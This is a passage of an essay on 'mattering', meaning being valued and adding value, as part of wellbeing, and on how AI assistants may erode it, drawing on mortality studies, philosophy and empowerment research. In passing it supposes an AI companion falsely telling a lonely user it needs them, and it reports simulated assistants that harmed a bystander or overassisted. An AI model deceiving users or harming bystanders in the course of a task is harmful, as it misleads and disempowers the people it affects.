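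Only 60 people had said they never or rarely felt useful. Their odds of dying, as opposed to keeping their physical abilities, were 4.1 times those of people who frequently felt useful. Adjusting for age and education reduced the ratio to 3.4, and also adjusting for smoking, drinking, exercise, volunteering, social ties, depressed mood and confidence in one's abilities reduced it to 3.1. Because the group was so small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.8. People who felt useful "sometimes" were no more likely to die than those who felt useful frequently.

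When an outcome is common, reading an odds ratio as a ratio of risks exaggerates the difference between groups. If 20 percent of one group die and 40 percent of another, the risk doubles, but the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, or 2.7 times. About a quarter of the sample died, so people who rarely felt useful had three times the odds of dying but less than three times the risk.

Poor health might also explain the result, since people who are getting weaker without anyone noticing may both help less and die sooner. Gruenewald and colleagues reduced this risk by starting with people who had no major disability, but 33 percent of those who rarely felt useful still had two or more chronic conditions, compared with 22 percent of those who frequently did. The final model left these conditions out because the groups did not differ significantly in them. A rough calculation from the published figures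 suggests that including them would have lowered the odds ratio by only about a tenth. Undiagnosed illness could have had a larger effect.

Purpose predicts survival too. In *Purpose in life is associated with mortality among community-dwelling older persons*, people near the top of the range for purpose died at about 57 percent of the rate of people near the bottom. The difference persisted after adjustments for disability, chronic conditions, depressive symptoms and income. Gruenewald and colleagues did not adjust for purpose, so the people in their study who felt useless may have died sooner because they lacked purpose. The health research gives a developer a reason to measure more than satisfaction, but it doesn't yet show that a mattering scale would do better than a purpose scale.

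### Giving and receiving support

Research on support separates the two halves of mattering more clearly because it compares what people do for others with what others do for them. In *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it*, Brown, Nesse and colleagues (2003) followed older married adults for five years. Those who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die. Receiving support made no difference to the risk of death once the researchers accounted for giving it.

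According to the University of Michigan's *People who give, live longer*, participants who reported helping nobody were more than twice as likely to die as those who gave some help. In the previous year, 75 percent of men and 72 percent of women had given unpaid practical help, and the rest may have included many people too frail to do so. Science News' *Giving Aid, Staying Alive* reports that the findings held up after adjustments for personality, but that the researchers wanted more work to rule out better health or greater wealth as the explanation.

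Studies disagree about how much better it is to give support than to receive it. In *Social Engagement and survival in people aged 50 years*, Mugisha and colleagues (2018) review research on older people's wellbeing. They cite some studies in which giving did more good and others in which the benefits were almost equal.

Programmes that give people something useful to do leave less uncertainty about cause and effect. *A Secret to Healthy Aging May Be What You Do for Others* describes the Baltimore Experience Corps, in which older adults mentored elementary school children. Taking part strengthened their generativity, the feeling of contributing to the next generation, so this feeling can change with a new role, even late in life. That finding alone doesn't show whether the change makes them healthier.

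If giving turns out to be the half of mattering that protects health, Rosenberg's General Mattering Scale is a poor tool for detecting the danger, because only one of its items measures how much other people depend on the respondent.

### Where mattering fits in a measure of flourishing

Developers who want more than a satisfaction score can build on existing work. In 2017 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a short measure of flourishing with five domains: close relationships, character and virtue, meaning and purpose, health (both physical and mental), and happiness together with satisfaction with life. People answer two questions for each domain on a scale from 0 to 10. A longer version adds two questions on financial and material stability. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests language models' answers, has adapted these domains.

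VanderWeele chose domains that nearly everyone wants and that people generally value for their own sake. Mattering arguably meets both conditions, at least among the Americans in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, but it has no domain of its own.

The two questions on close relationships don't measure mattering directly. They cover whether people are content with their friendships and relationships, and whether these are as satisfying as they would like. The manager, who gets on well with everybody and has a loving family, could answer 9 to both. One of the questions on character and virtue is about whether the person always acts to promote good. This is closer to adding value, but it covers the person's conduct, not whether anyone benefits. A manager who is still willing to help, but whom nobody asks, could give the same answer as last year.

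The loss is most likely to appear under meaning and purpose, because one question there asks how far people feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. The question seems to measure something important. King and Hicks describe a survey of more than 7,000 older adults in which higher answers predicted faster walking, better social connections and a lower risk of divorce over the next four years. But things can be worthwhile without being useful to anyone else, so someone might give a high score because of a garden, a faith or a half-finished novel.

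Suppose the manager's answer to that question falls from 8 to 4 and the other nine answers stay the same. The average over the five domains drops by 0.4 points. A developer who looked at the domains separately would see the score for meaning and purpose fall by 2 points, but could not tell whether the manager had lost faith in the firm's products, grown bored with the work or stopped being needed. Two more questions, on how much other people value the manager and how much they rely on the manager for help, would show whether the last explanation was the right one.

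## The case that mattering is a fact about one's life

The answers to those two questions would record what the manager believes, which could be wrong. Some philosophers think that being wrong would be bad in itself. On their view, it is good for people to be valued by others and to make a difference to them. Someone who falsely believes that they matter in these ways lacks that good, however pleasant the belief is. Defenders of this view can accept that feelings also contribute to wellbeing.

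### The experience machine

Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes on the brain, while neuropsychologists supply the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose the experiences in advance, and once inside they believe everything is really happening. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. One reason he gave was that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Someone in the tank might feel like a beloved village doctor without having cured anyone.

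People might also refuse because they have children to look after, or because they prefer the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this preference in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives. Roughly half chose to stay. If contact with reality outweighed everything else, nearly all of them should have left, so attachment to a familiar life probably explains part of the usual refusal.

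But the other half were willing to give up the only life they knew for one they knew nothing about except that it was real. That suggests many people care about reality, though less than Nozick's original case implies.

### A helper whom nobody needs

A more ordinary case avoids the problem of switching lives. Suppose colleagues notice that the manager has been low since they stopped asking questions, and they agree to start again. They bring problems that the assistant has already solved, listen carefully, say thank you and ignore the advice. The manager cheers up, and would answer any questionnaire about mattering the same way as in the years when colleagues used the advice.

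If this seems sad, the reason can't be a preference for the status quo, because nobody has to leave a familiar life. The case also separates the two parts of mattering, feeling valued and adding value. Colleagues who go to this much trouble probably care about the manager, so the manager is right to feel valued and wrong only about adding value. If they were pretending because their bonuses depended on the manager's morale, the manager would be wrong about both. An AI companion that falsely tells a lonely user that it needs them puts that user in a similar position.

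Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) argues that such deception is bad for its victim. Nagel considers a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back without his ever knowing. Nagel argues that discovering the betrayal would make the man unhappy because being betrayed is bad for him whether or not he finds out. Similarly, a manager who learned about the colleagues' pretence would be upset about the months of wasted advice as well as the discovery itself.

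A hedonist can explain the reaction differently. Deceptions usually come out, so people learn to dread them and find it hard to imagine one that never does. Crisp adds that people may value accomplishment because admiring it helped their ancestors' communities, not because it is good in itself. Such explanations weaken the evidence from intuition. But evolution also explains why people like pleasure, so a hedonist who relies on the evolutionary argument has to say why it doesn't discredit pleasure as well.

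### What the facts have to be

Philosophers who think feelings aren't enough disagree about what else a person needs. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, holds that meaning arises when people love things that are worthy of love and engage with them actively. This standard excludes people who are bored by valuable work, people who love smoking pot all day, and people who admire a good cause but do nothing for it.

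Wolf's examples of things people love include philosophy, the cello and a garden, so someone compiling a dictionary that no one is waiting for could live a meaningful life without mattering to anybody. Wolf's account therefore supports the claim that facts count, but doesn't give special weight to the fact of being needed. It also leaves open whether an effort has to succeed. Wolf notes that people don't always help what they love, since they spoil their children and overwater their plants, but counts both honouring and promoting something as engagement. The deceived manager, who cares about the colleagues and tries hard to help them, might still qualify as living a meaningful life.

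The deceived manager would not count as mattering under a standard that requires usefulness. Gheaus and Herzog's *The goods of work (other than money!)* lists excellence, community, recognition and social contribution as four goods that paid work can provide besides income. A lonely gravedigger can contribute a great deal while having none of the other three. Someone can also have those three in a useless or even harmful job, as some jobs in finance were before the 2008 crash. The manager likewise has skill, company and thanks, but contributes nothing.

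Gheaus and Herzog mainly argue that it is unjust if the labour market leaves some people without these goods, because most people have to spend so much of their time working that they have few chances to find them elsewhere. They are more cautious about wellbeing, saying that the goods contribute to it at least when people want them.

In *Good Work*, Tyssedal (2023) thinks listing contribution alongside the other goods of work underrates it. People can usually find friends or develop their talents more easily outside work, where they don't have to fit their activities around what others need. They have reason to want the work itself mainly if they want part of their lives to be about other people's good. This means more than wanting others to do well. A parent could pay for a child's care and still want to do some of it. But Tyssedal calls it "contribution-fetishism" to value one's own part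 without caring about the people it helps.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee extends the argument beyond work. In a symposium that Cornelissen (2021) edited, she says that people have a deep interest in being able to support others, and that they "need to be needed." She thinks this interest is strong enough to give them a right to the resources and opportunities they need to try to support others, but not a right to a friend or to someone to look after. Her example is an older person who gets a different carer every week. The care may be excellent, but the person never knows any carer long enough to ask how their daughter is. By this standard, the manager would have a complaint if the firm forbade colleagues to ask the manager for advice, but probably not if the colleagues preferred to ask the assistant.

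Martin O'Neill, another philosopher at the symposium, raised the case of Captain Boycott, a land agent whom Irish villagers shunned in 1880. O'Neill thought they had violated no right, because on the traditional liberal view nobody owes anyone else their company. Brownlee replied that Boycott could return to England, where plenty of people would acknowledge him. She contrasted him with a man who spent nearly 20 years on the streets and said he preferred being hit to being ignored. If having other people to turn to weakens a person's claim to be acknowledged, the manager whose sister calls every evening for advice has a weaker claim than a manager who lives alone.

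Brownlee's right is only a right to try, but it depends on the value of succeeding. In a review of Brownlee's book *Being Sure of Each Other*, Collins argues that opportunities to connect with people have value only because connection does. By the same reasoning, opportunities to help would be worth little unless helping were good for the helper. The deceived manager has plenty of opportunities to help, but every attempt fails.

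In *The Mattering Instinct* (2026), the philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein suggests why people want their contribution to be real. Living things prioritize their own survival, but humans can reflect on how much attention they give themselves, and they want to deserve it. Some look for proof that they do in their relationships, others in religion, in achievement or in outdoing their rivals. The mattering she describes is closer to existential mattering than to mattering to particular people.

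Goldstein's claim is about what people long for, and it supports the factual view because a false belief can't make anyone deserving. But even a deep longing may not be worth satisfying, as Parfit's example of the addict shows.

### When a machine would have done as well

Now suppose that colleagues do use the manager's advice, and that one answer saves a colleague ten hours. Before the assistant arrived, the colleague would have lost those hours without the manager. Today the assistant would save the same ten hours at no cost. A person's counterfactual difference is the outcome with them minus the outcome without them, so the manager's has fallen from 10 − 0 = 10 hours to 10 − 10 = 0, though the advice is the same.

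Contributing can't consist only of making a counterfactual difference. Imagine two strong swimmers who see a child drowning. The nearer one pulls the child out, and the other would have done so a moment later. The rescuer saved the child, even though the child would have survived anyway. If the counterfactual difference were the only measure of contribution, nobody would deserve any credit for the rescue. People therefore also value being the one who did it.

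The desire for a meaningful life can put helpers in competition with one another. In an example from *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, two scientists, Andy and Beth, apply for the only available grant. Whoever gets it will find a cure for cancer, and the other will achieve nothing significant. Patients have no reason to care who gets it, but a scientist for whom the work is a meaningful vocation wants to be "the person who succeeds."

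Most people would think less of a swimmer who pushed another rescuer aside to make the rescue. If being the one who helped is a good, it seems to count only when the person in need is no worse off for it, or is glad to accept the loss. When a manager makes a colleague wait a day for an answer that the assistant could give in seconds, the colleague is doing the manager a favor by waiting, more than the manager is doing one by answering.

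Being wanted as a particular person is different again. A child who looks for a parent in the audience at a school play wants that parent to be there, so even a more attentive spectator couldn't do as well. Wolf describes staying up all night sewing a daughter's butterfly costume to get the angle of the wings right. A shop might sell better wings, but it couldn't sell a costume that the girl's mother made. Most of the manager's colleagues wanted an answer, so the assistant could replace the manager for them, but someone who came for the manager's company would still come.

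In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm focus on whether a person brought about a result themselves. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Buying a winning lottery ticket is a poor achievement because the result depends on luck. When a machine takes over a task, the worker contributes less or nothing. Workers who keep their jobs may only maintain the machine or follow its instructions, like a warehouse worker who collects goods along a route an algorithm planned. Danaher and Nyholm call these lost chances to achieve something "achievement gaps."

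In Danaher and Nyholm's view, the manager couldn't close such a gap by working out every answer by hand, because arbitrarily added difficulty earns no extra credit. They first suggest compensating workers with more autonomy, new skills and better company, but they doubt that this would satisfy someone whose remaining job is to staple paper.

People can face an achievement gap without facing a mattering gap. Danaher and Nyholm compare maintenance workers to a musician's road crew, whose work they consider less valuable than the performance. But the concert can't go ahead unless someone sets up the sound system. People who move from making things to keeping the machines running may achieve less in this sense and yet have more people relying on them.

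In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) adds that some gaps don't amount to an overall loss. To show that automation leaves people with fewer chances to achieve things, Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that it removes more chances than it creates. Whether it does is an empirical question that philosophy alone can't answer.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians faced the problem of replaceability unusually suddenly. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Someone else might always have found the same proof ten years later, so part of the difference a mathematician makes has always been finding it sooner. If a model could find the proof in an hour, the mathematician has brought it forward by only an hour.

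Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July, most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that those who start conventional projects now may be preparing for careers that won't exist.

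That reason concerns students' prospects, but Tsimerman has also written that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving and might not want to continue without it. He shifted his own research towards AI safety and has since joined OpenAI, according to Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026). He may have gained a new chance to achieve something as he lost an old one, and Scripter thinks this kind of gain could offset the losses.

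Tsimerman's decision to take no students also ends a way of mattering that doesn't depend on being first. His own adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him one seemingly impossible problem after another so that he would learn what made them hard. Sarnak also invited Jonathan Pila to Princeton to explain a new method, and asked whether a very good student could sit in. Tsimerman combined Pila's method with his own work to prove an important case of the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic and geometry. Having a machine that could prove the theorem would not have replaced what Sarnak did for Tsimerman. Each year that Tsimerman takes no students, he gives up the chance to do the same for someone else.

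The mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) denies in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that abundant machine proofs make human research meaningless. He says its value lies in human engagement, whether people pursue it for insight, for sport or for the joy of the craft. These are good reasons to keep doing mathematics, but they mostly concern what mathematicians get from it. For example, someone may greatly enjoy proving a known theorem again without adding value to anyone else's life.

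Braverman also argues that society will need people with mathematical training to keep control of automated systems, and that mathematicians will have to decide among themselves which questions are worth pursuing. This is a stronger reason to think mathematicians will still matter, because a machine can't take over a job whose purpose is to keep people in charge. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise want the profession to give less credit for proving a result first and more for understanding, judgment and communication. These roles would let mathematicians contribute without beating a machine to a proof, though that may not help those who, like Tsimerman, "just want to win."

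For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia and was surprised to find that many of them, unlike Tsimerman, were optimistic. In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) advises students to carry on, in response to messages like one from an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and no longer knew what to do. Established mathematicians have colleagues and students who already know what they contribute, while the undergraduate has to guess whether anyone will need a mathematician in ten years.

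### Who decides what has worth

Wolf's condition that people love something worthy raises the question of who decides what is worthy. Wolf doesn't leave this to each person, because they may be wrong. The philosopher Steven Luper avoids the question by counting any goal a person attains as an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm object that a serial killer could then achieve as much as Einstein.

Braverman answers that the mathematical community assigns worth to theorems, and may change its mind when proofs become easy to produce. He compares this to the price of gold, which would collapse within hours if someone invented alchemy. But if a mathematician's life is better because of the worth of their theorems, it could get worse just as quickly. This resembles Plant's objection to the life-satisfaction theory, except that the community changes its mind rather than the individual.

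The question is easier when someone helps particular people. If a colleague follows the manager's advice and gets a reliable supplier, the colleague is better off by their own standards, and nobody needs a general theory of worth to see that. People still disagree about some cases, such as whether doing a friend's homework helps the friend. But the parent in Reinhart and colleagues' study who reported contributing nothing, after a week of driving and feeding the children, was mistaken, and someone who thinks mattering is a fact can say so, whatever American culture counts as a contribution.

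Overruling people about their own lives invites the objection that it is paternalistic. Collins warns that anyone who accepts a right like Brownlee's has to answer this objection, even if the right covers only abilities and opportunities. The objection would also apply to a developer who arranged for colleagues to keep asking the manager questions when the manager would prefer quiet.

### A good that nobody feels

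It is also hard to see how a fact can benefit someone if it never affects their experience. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Years later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Parfit has got what he wanted, but hardly anyone would say his life has gone better as a result.

Defenders of the factual view can reply that the stranger's recovery had nothing to do with what Parfit did, and that only facts about a person's own efforts and relationships count. Those facts would still include whether the manager's advice helped. But this restriction leaves a puzzle about success that a person doesn't notice. Suppose the assistant draws its answers from guides that the manager wrote years ago and has forgotten. The manager's efforts are helping people every day, yet it is much less clear that this success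 is good for the manager than that the colleagues' pretence is bad.

One way to explain the difference is to require both the fact of mattering and the feeling of it. Suppose we rate each from 0 to 10. The deceived manager scores 8 for feeling and 0 for fact, and the author of the forgotten guides scores the reverse. If the value is the smaller of the two numbers rather than their sum, both people get 0 instead of 8, and only someone who really helps and knows it gets the full benefit. The deceived manager then loses a good they used to have, while the author of the guides only fails to gain one.

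Wolf's account has a similar structure, as does Gheaus and Herzog's cautious claim that the goods of work benefit people at least when they want them. Wolf requires both love and a worthy object. On such views, a contribution does little good for a contributor who doesn't care about it, but feeling that one contributes isn't enough either.

A critic can still accept that the deceived manager's life is less meaningful but deny that it is worse for the manager. Wolf leaves room for this reply by treating meaning as distinct from happiness. She says visiting a sick brother or losing a night's sleep over a costume may not be in her own interest at all.

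But Wolf also thinks that people have good reason to want meaning for those they care about. Suppose a parent could choose between two lives that would feel exactly the same to their child. In one, the child grows up to help people who are glad of it, and in the other, those people only pretend to be glad. Most parents would choose the first for the child's own sake, which is hard to explain if the second would be just as good for the child. If those parents are right, a questionnaire can't measure everything that is good for a person, because the child would give the same answers in both lives.

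## The case that assistants should simply help

A developer can accept that mattering, or the feeling of mattering, is part of wellbeing and still build an assistant that doesn't take it into account. On this view, an assistant should give people the help they ask for, and people should decide for themselves whom to rely on and whom to be useful to. The manager may have lost something of value, but the colleagues were never obliged to bring the manager their problems.

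### The cost of an unmet need

The argument is strongest when people can't do without help. In *Forced Intimacy*, Dow (2024) describes living independently with cerebral palsy but never having had complete freedom, because every car journey depends on someone else. Dow's title comes from a 2017 essay by the disability activist Mia Mingus. Forced intimacy is the physical or personal closeness that disabled people have to accept from others to get what they need. In a passage that Stimpunks' *Forced Intimacy* reprints, Mingus recalls strange men making offensive comments while pushing her wheelchair through airports.

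A helper and the person helped can experience the same event very differently. Linton (2025), a performer who uses a wheelchair, was due on stage when the only elevator from the dressing rooms broke down. People who had never practised doing so hurriedly carried Linton and the wheelchair up the stairs. They cheerfully treated it as a success, but Linton found it unsafe. The helpers could truthfully have reported on a mattering questionnaire that evening that they had made a difference to someone. A working elevator would have denied them that chance, but nobody thinks a theatre should leave its elevator broken to provide it.

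An assistant can be like the elevator. Since 2015, the app Be My Eyes has connected blind people by video with sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows. A blind writer in Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* found the idea of relying on volunteers appalling and preferred a machine, because self-sufficiency meant "excising other people from the equation as much as possible." Each time a blind person uses software instead, a volunteer loses a chance to help.

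The person who gets the help may also gain chances to matter. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) reports on blind and low-vision people who used Be My AI, which describes images automatically. One used to pretend to be happy when opening Christmas cards, and could now respond to what the card showed. Another joined in more at home by using it to tell puzzles apart by the pictures on their boxes. Others used it for parenting and exchanging gifts. If sighted relatives had insisted on describing things themselves, they would have felt more useful, but their blind relative would have had fewer ways to contribute.

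Some blind writers are less sure that independence should be the aim. Disability Debrief's *A scrambled breakfast* describes growing up with parents who regarded asking for any help as a failure, an attitude the writer now thinks got in the way of learning to build interdependent relationships. Daveed Mandell wonders whether visual-assistance apps have led blind people into a new dependence. These doubts about never needing anyone don't justify making someone else wait for help. The case for meeting needs requires only that the person who needs help can choose between asking a neighbour and using a machine.

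### The burden of being needed

Helpers may also be glad of a replacement. Suppose a woman's father has dementia and calls her eleven times a day to ask where his keys are. On the General Mattering Scale's question about how much other people rely on her, she would choose the highest answer. The question doesn't cover whether she wants to be relied on. If an assistant answered nine of the calls, her score might fall even though she was getting her first full night's sleep in months.

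This burden falls unequally, since women do most of the world's unpaid care. It is also hard to refuse. In an interview with the Bay Area Reporter, Mingus compared what disabled people face with men's sense of entitlement to women's time, attention and labour, and said that there can be serious consequences for saying no. A developer who tried to preserve every form of being needed would preserve these burdens too. The encouraging research on giving help doesn't settle the matter, because some of the helpers studied, such as the Baltimore mentors, had volunteered.

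Whether assistants relieve the people with the heaviest burdens depends on which tasks the assistants take over. Software can write to an insurer, but it can't lift someone out of a bath. A daughter caring for her father might still have to do his laundry but lose the conversations in which he asked for her advice.

### Requests made for the helper's sake

When the manager's colleagues started bringing problems that the assistant had already solved, they were helping the manager and needed nothing themselves. An assistant that referred its users to the manager for the manager's benefit would produce more of these requests. A defender of simply helping concludes that nothing of value is lost when such requests stop.

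The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this thought even to parenting. The Independent quotes him as saying it is "quite conceivable" that once technology is mature enough, "you would in fact be slightly harming your child" by doing some of the parenting yourself. In that case, a father who insisted on bathing his daughter would be harming her slightly to meet his own need to be useful.

This argument covers only requests whose sole purpose is to please the helper, and few real requests are like that. Wallace called asking for help an act of generosity, but a colleague who asks partly out of kindness may still use the answer, or learn about a problem that nobody had thought to put to the assistant. The daughter in the bath may also want her father in particular. An assistant that sees one typed question can't tell whether the request has any purpose besides pleasing the helper.

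### What people could do with the time

The fourth, more hopeful argument is that if assistants take over the help people must give, people will have more time for the help they want to give. Two philosophers have asked what would happen if machines took over nearly everything.

John Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) welcomes the end of work. According to the publisher's description in WorldCat's *Automation and utopia*, work is a source of misery for most people, and without it they could spend their time inventing games and exploring virtual worlds. Danaher is more worried about automation in the rest of life. IEET's *Automation and Utopia is now available* lists among his central claims that automating technologies undermine achievement, distract and manipulate people, and make the world harder to understand.

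He considers two remedies. The first is a "Cyborg Utopia," in which people would merge with machines to keep up with them. The Dublin Review of Books reports that he rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and keep them working. He prefers the second, a "Virtual Utopia" of games. Games can provide some mattering, since a team depends on its goalkeeper even though nobody outside needs the match. But the players created that need, and it lasts only as long as they want to play.

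In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which "human efforts are not needed for any practical purpose." In a review, Chace explains that the book distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which there are no jobs for humans, from deep redundancy, in which most of what people do in their free time also loses its point. For example, someone who runs to stay healthy has no reason to run if a treatment does the same for the heart. Bostrom considers the loss of jobs the easier problem.

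He offers five defences against futility. One is artificial purpose, such as climbing Everest when nobody needs to. Another is "sociocultural entanglement," which includes caring for someone you love or making a present by hand. This comes closest to mattering, because the recipient wants the effort to come from a particular person. Chace doubts that a solved world is possible, since every challenge people have overcome so far has revealed several more.

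The manager's world is far from solved. Many people still have unmet needs, and the manager could use the free hours to train apprentices or drive a neighbour to the hospital. But having free time doesn't guarantee that anyone will need the manager, and nine years' knowledge of which suppliers to trust won't help with driving. The defender has to hope that people will find new ways to be useful about as fast as they lose the old ones. Evidence on people who retire by choice is relevant to that hope, though most of them also have a pension.

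### The paternalism objection

Someone who finds this hope too optimistic might want assistants to protect mattering directly, perhaps by telling users to ask a colleague first. The defender objects that this is paternalism, because the developer would be overriding people's choices for their own good. It might be worse than ordinary paternalism, because the colleague would wait longer so that the manager could benefit.

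OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, makes a similar argument about instructions in general. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Laukkonen and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing, but in *Positive Alignment* they also ask who has the standing to define it: individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions.

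*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for wellbeing, replies that people who choose freely in their own interest don't necessarily end up better off. It cites research linking self-focused attention to depression and anxiety, and other research in which encouraging people to be kind to others raised their own wellbeing. It also concedes that people resist heavy-handed guidance. If an assistant nagged the manager's colleagues to be sociable, they would probably switch to a different one.

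Respecting people's choices is also different from training on their ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used 360 artificial prompts to test a reward model. The model sometimes scored replies that could disempower the user above alternatives that wouldn't, possibly because people prefer such replies in the short term. A developer who wants to leave people in charge of their own lives therefore needs some signal other than ratings.

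### More options instead of more welfare

One proposal is to train assistants to enlarge what people are able to do, without deciding what is good for them. Its usual measure is empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

Empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

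Here A is the person's action and S the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If a person can reach any of eight distinct outcomes at will and chooses each with equal probability, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits beforehand and zero afterwards, so their empowerment is 3 bits. If they press one of eight buttons but the outcome is random, knowing which button they pressed doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so their empowerment is 0.

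The maximum is taken over all the ways the person could choose, so someone who always picks the same outcome still has 3 bits of empowerment. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, the measure counts only potential influence.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that machines assist people by raising their empowerment instead of guessing their goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps programmers. They reasoned that typing something predictable gives a programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

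They trained the assistant without needing anyone to rate answers. Another language model, standing in for a human, wrote solutions to 4,138 programming problems, and they cut each solution at a random point. A model then estimated the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to supply the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and then to stop.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions had a length limit, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and they were about half as long, so the programmers may have preferred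 it only because it interrupted them less. The study measured what they preferred and did, but not whether they ended up with more control.

The method could still correct assistants' tendency to help too much. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models helping simulated students stepped in earlier and more often than human helpers did, and often gave away much of the solution.

Counting options can also reward useless ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces over three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so they have eight choices, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in total. The second interface lets the person achieve any of the four goals they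 might have but scores only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would offer the switches instead.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid this by counting attainable goals. In the version they favour, a person's power is the logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities of attaining each goal. Eight goals that the person can attain with certainty give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as before. Eight goals with a 50 percent chance each give log₂ (8 × ¼) = 1 bit, so unreliable options count for much less.

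### Options that nobody else needs

Having many options doesn't make a person matter. Suppose the manager had eight ways to spend the afternoon before the assistant arrived and still has eight, but taking a walk has replaced helping a colleague as one of them. The score is 3 bits in both cases.

Some versions of the measure would count being needed as a loss. Ellis and colleagues use "effective empowerment," which is easier to compute because it depends on what people do rather than everything they could do. If the manager promises to be home every evening for the sister's call, and keeping the promise rules out four of eight equally likely plans, effective empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2. An assistant that maximized it would have a reason to discourage the sister from calling.

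Empowerment could, in principle, capture some of the manager's loss. If the manager can recommend any of eight suppliers and colleagues follow the advice, the manager determines which supplier the firm uses, which gives 3 bits of empowerment. If nobody asks for the advice, that falls to zero. But the score would also be 3 bits if the manager could only choose among eight ways of ruining the project, whereas adding value requires that the influence make other people better off. Heitzig and Potham come close to this point when they say that they did not study people's capability to affect other people's power and goals.

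The measure also depends on whose options the developer counts. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, say that choosing whom to empower is a key consideration. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) points out that training improves the answer to the user, and that the standard chat format has a single role for "the user," which leaves no place for the manager.

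Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated what can happen to such a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In small grids with walls and boxes, a software assistant helped one simulated person while another pursued their own goals. An assistant that maximized the user's effective empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly moving assistant did in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that instead inferred the user's goal and worked towards it did so in 49 to 96 percent of layouts. The 96 percent came from assistants that could freeze the bystander in place. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

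Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where a user-only assistant had harmed the bystander, and did not change significantly in the rest, though the user reached fewer goals. These are toy worlds, but they show that helping one person can unintentionally harm another. Even the joint objective would protect only the bystander's control over events, and the manager could have complete control of a quiet office that nobody visits.

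### When everyone chooses freely

The most serious objection to simply helping is that people can each choose freely and sensibly and still all end up worse off. An engineer who asks the assistant instead of a colleague saves time, but the colleague loses the experience of being needed. If every engineer does this, nobody gets asked, even though they may all value being asked more than the time they save. No engineer can prevent this alone, because going back to asking colleagues wouldn't make colleagues ask in return. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a similar worry that human control can erode through many transfers to AI, each unremarkable on its own.

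If this is right, the engineers' choices show that each prefers a faster answer given what the others are doing, not that they prefer a firm in which nobody needs anyone. Giving everyone more options wouldn't solve the problem either, because asking a colleague is always an option.

The defender can answer that when people's free choices add up to a bad result for the group, the remedy is an agreement among them rather than an assistant that withholds help. The engineers could agree to take design questions to one another first, with exceptions for urgent questions and for anyone who finds asking humiliating or unsafe. An assistant that reminded them of this rule would be following their instructions. But they would have to notice the loss before agreeing to anything, and each of them sees their own questions getting answered faster.

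## Can satisfaction hold up while mattering falls?

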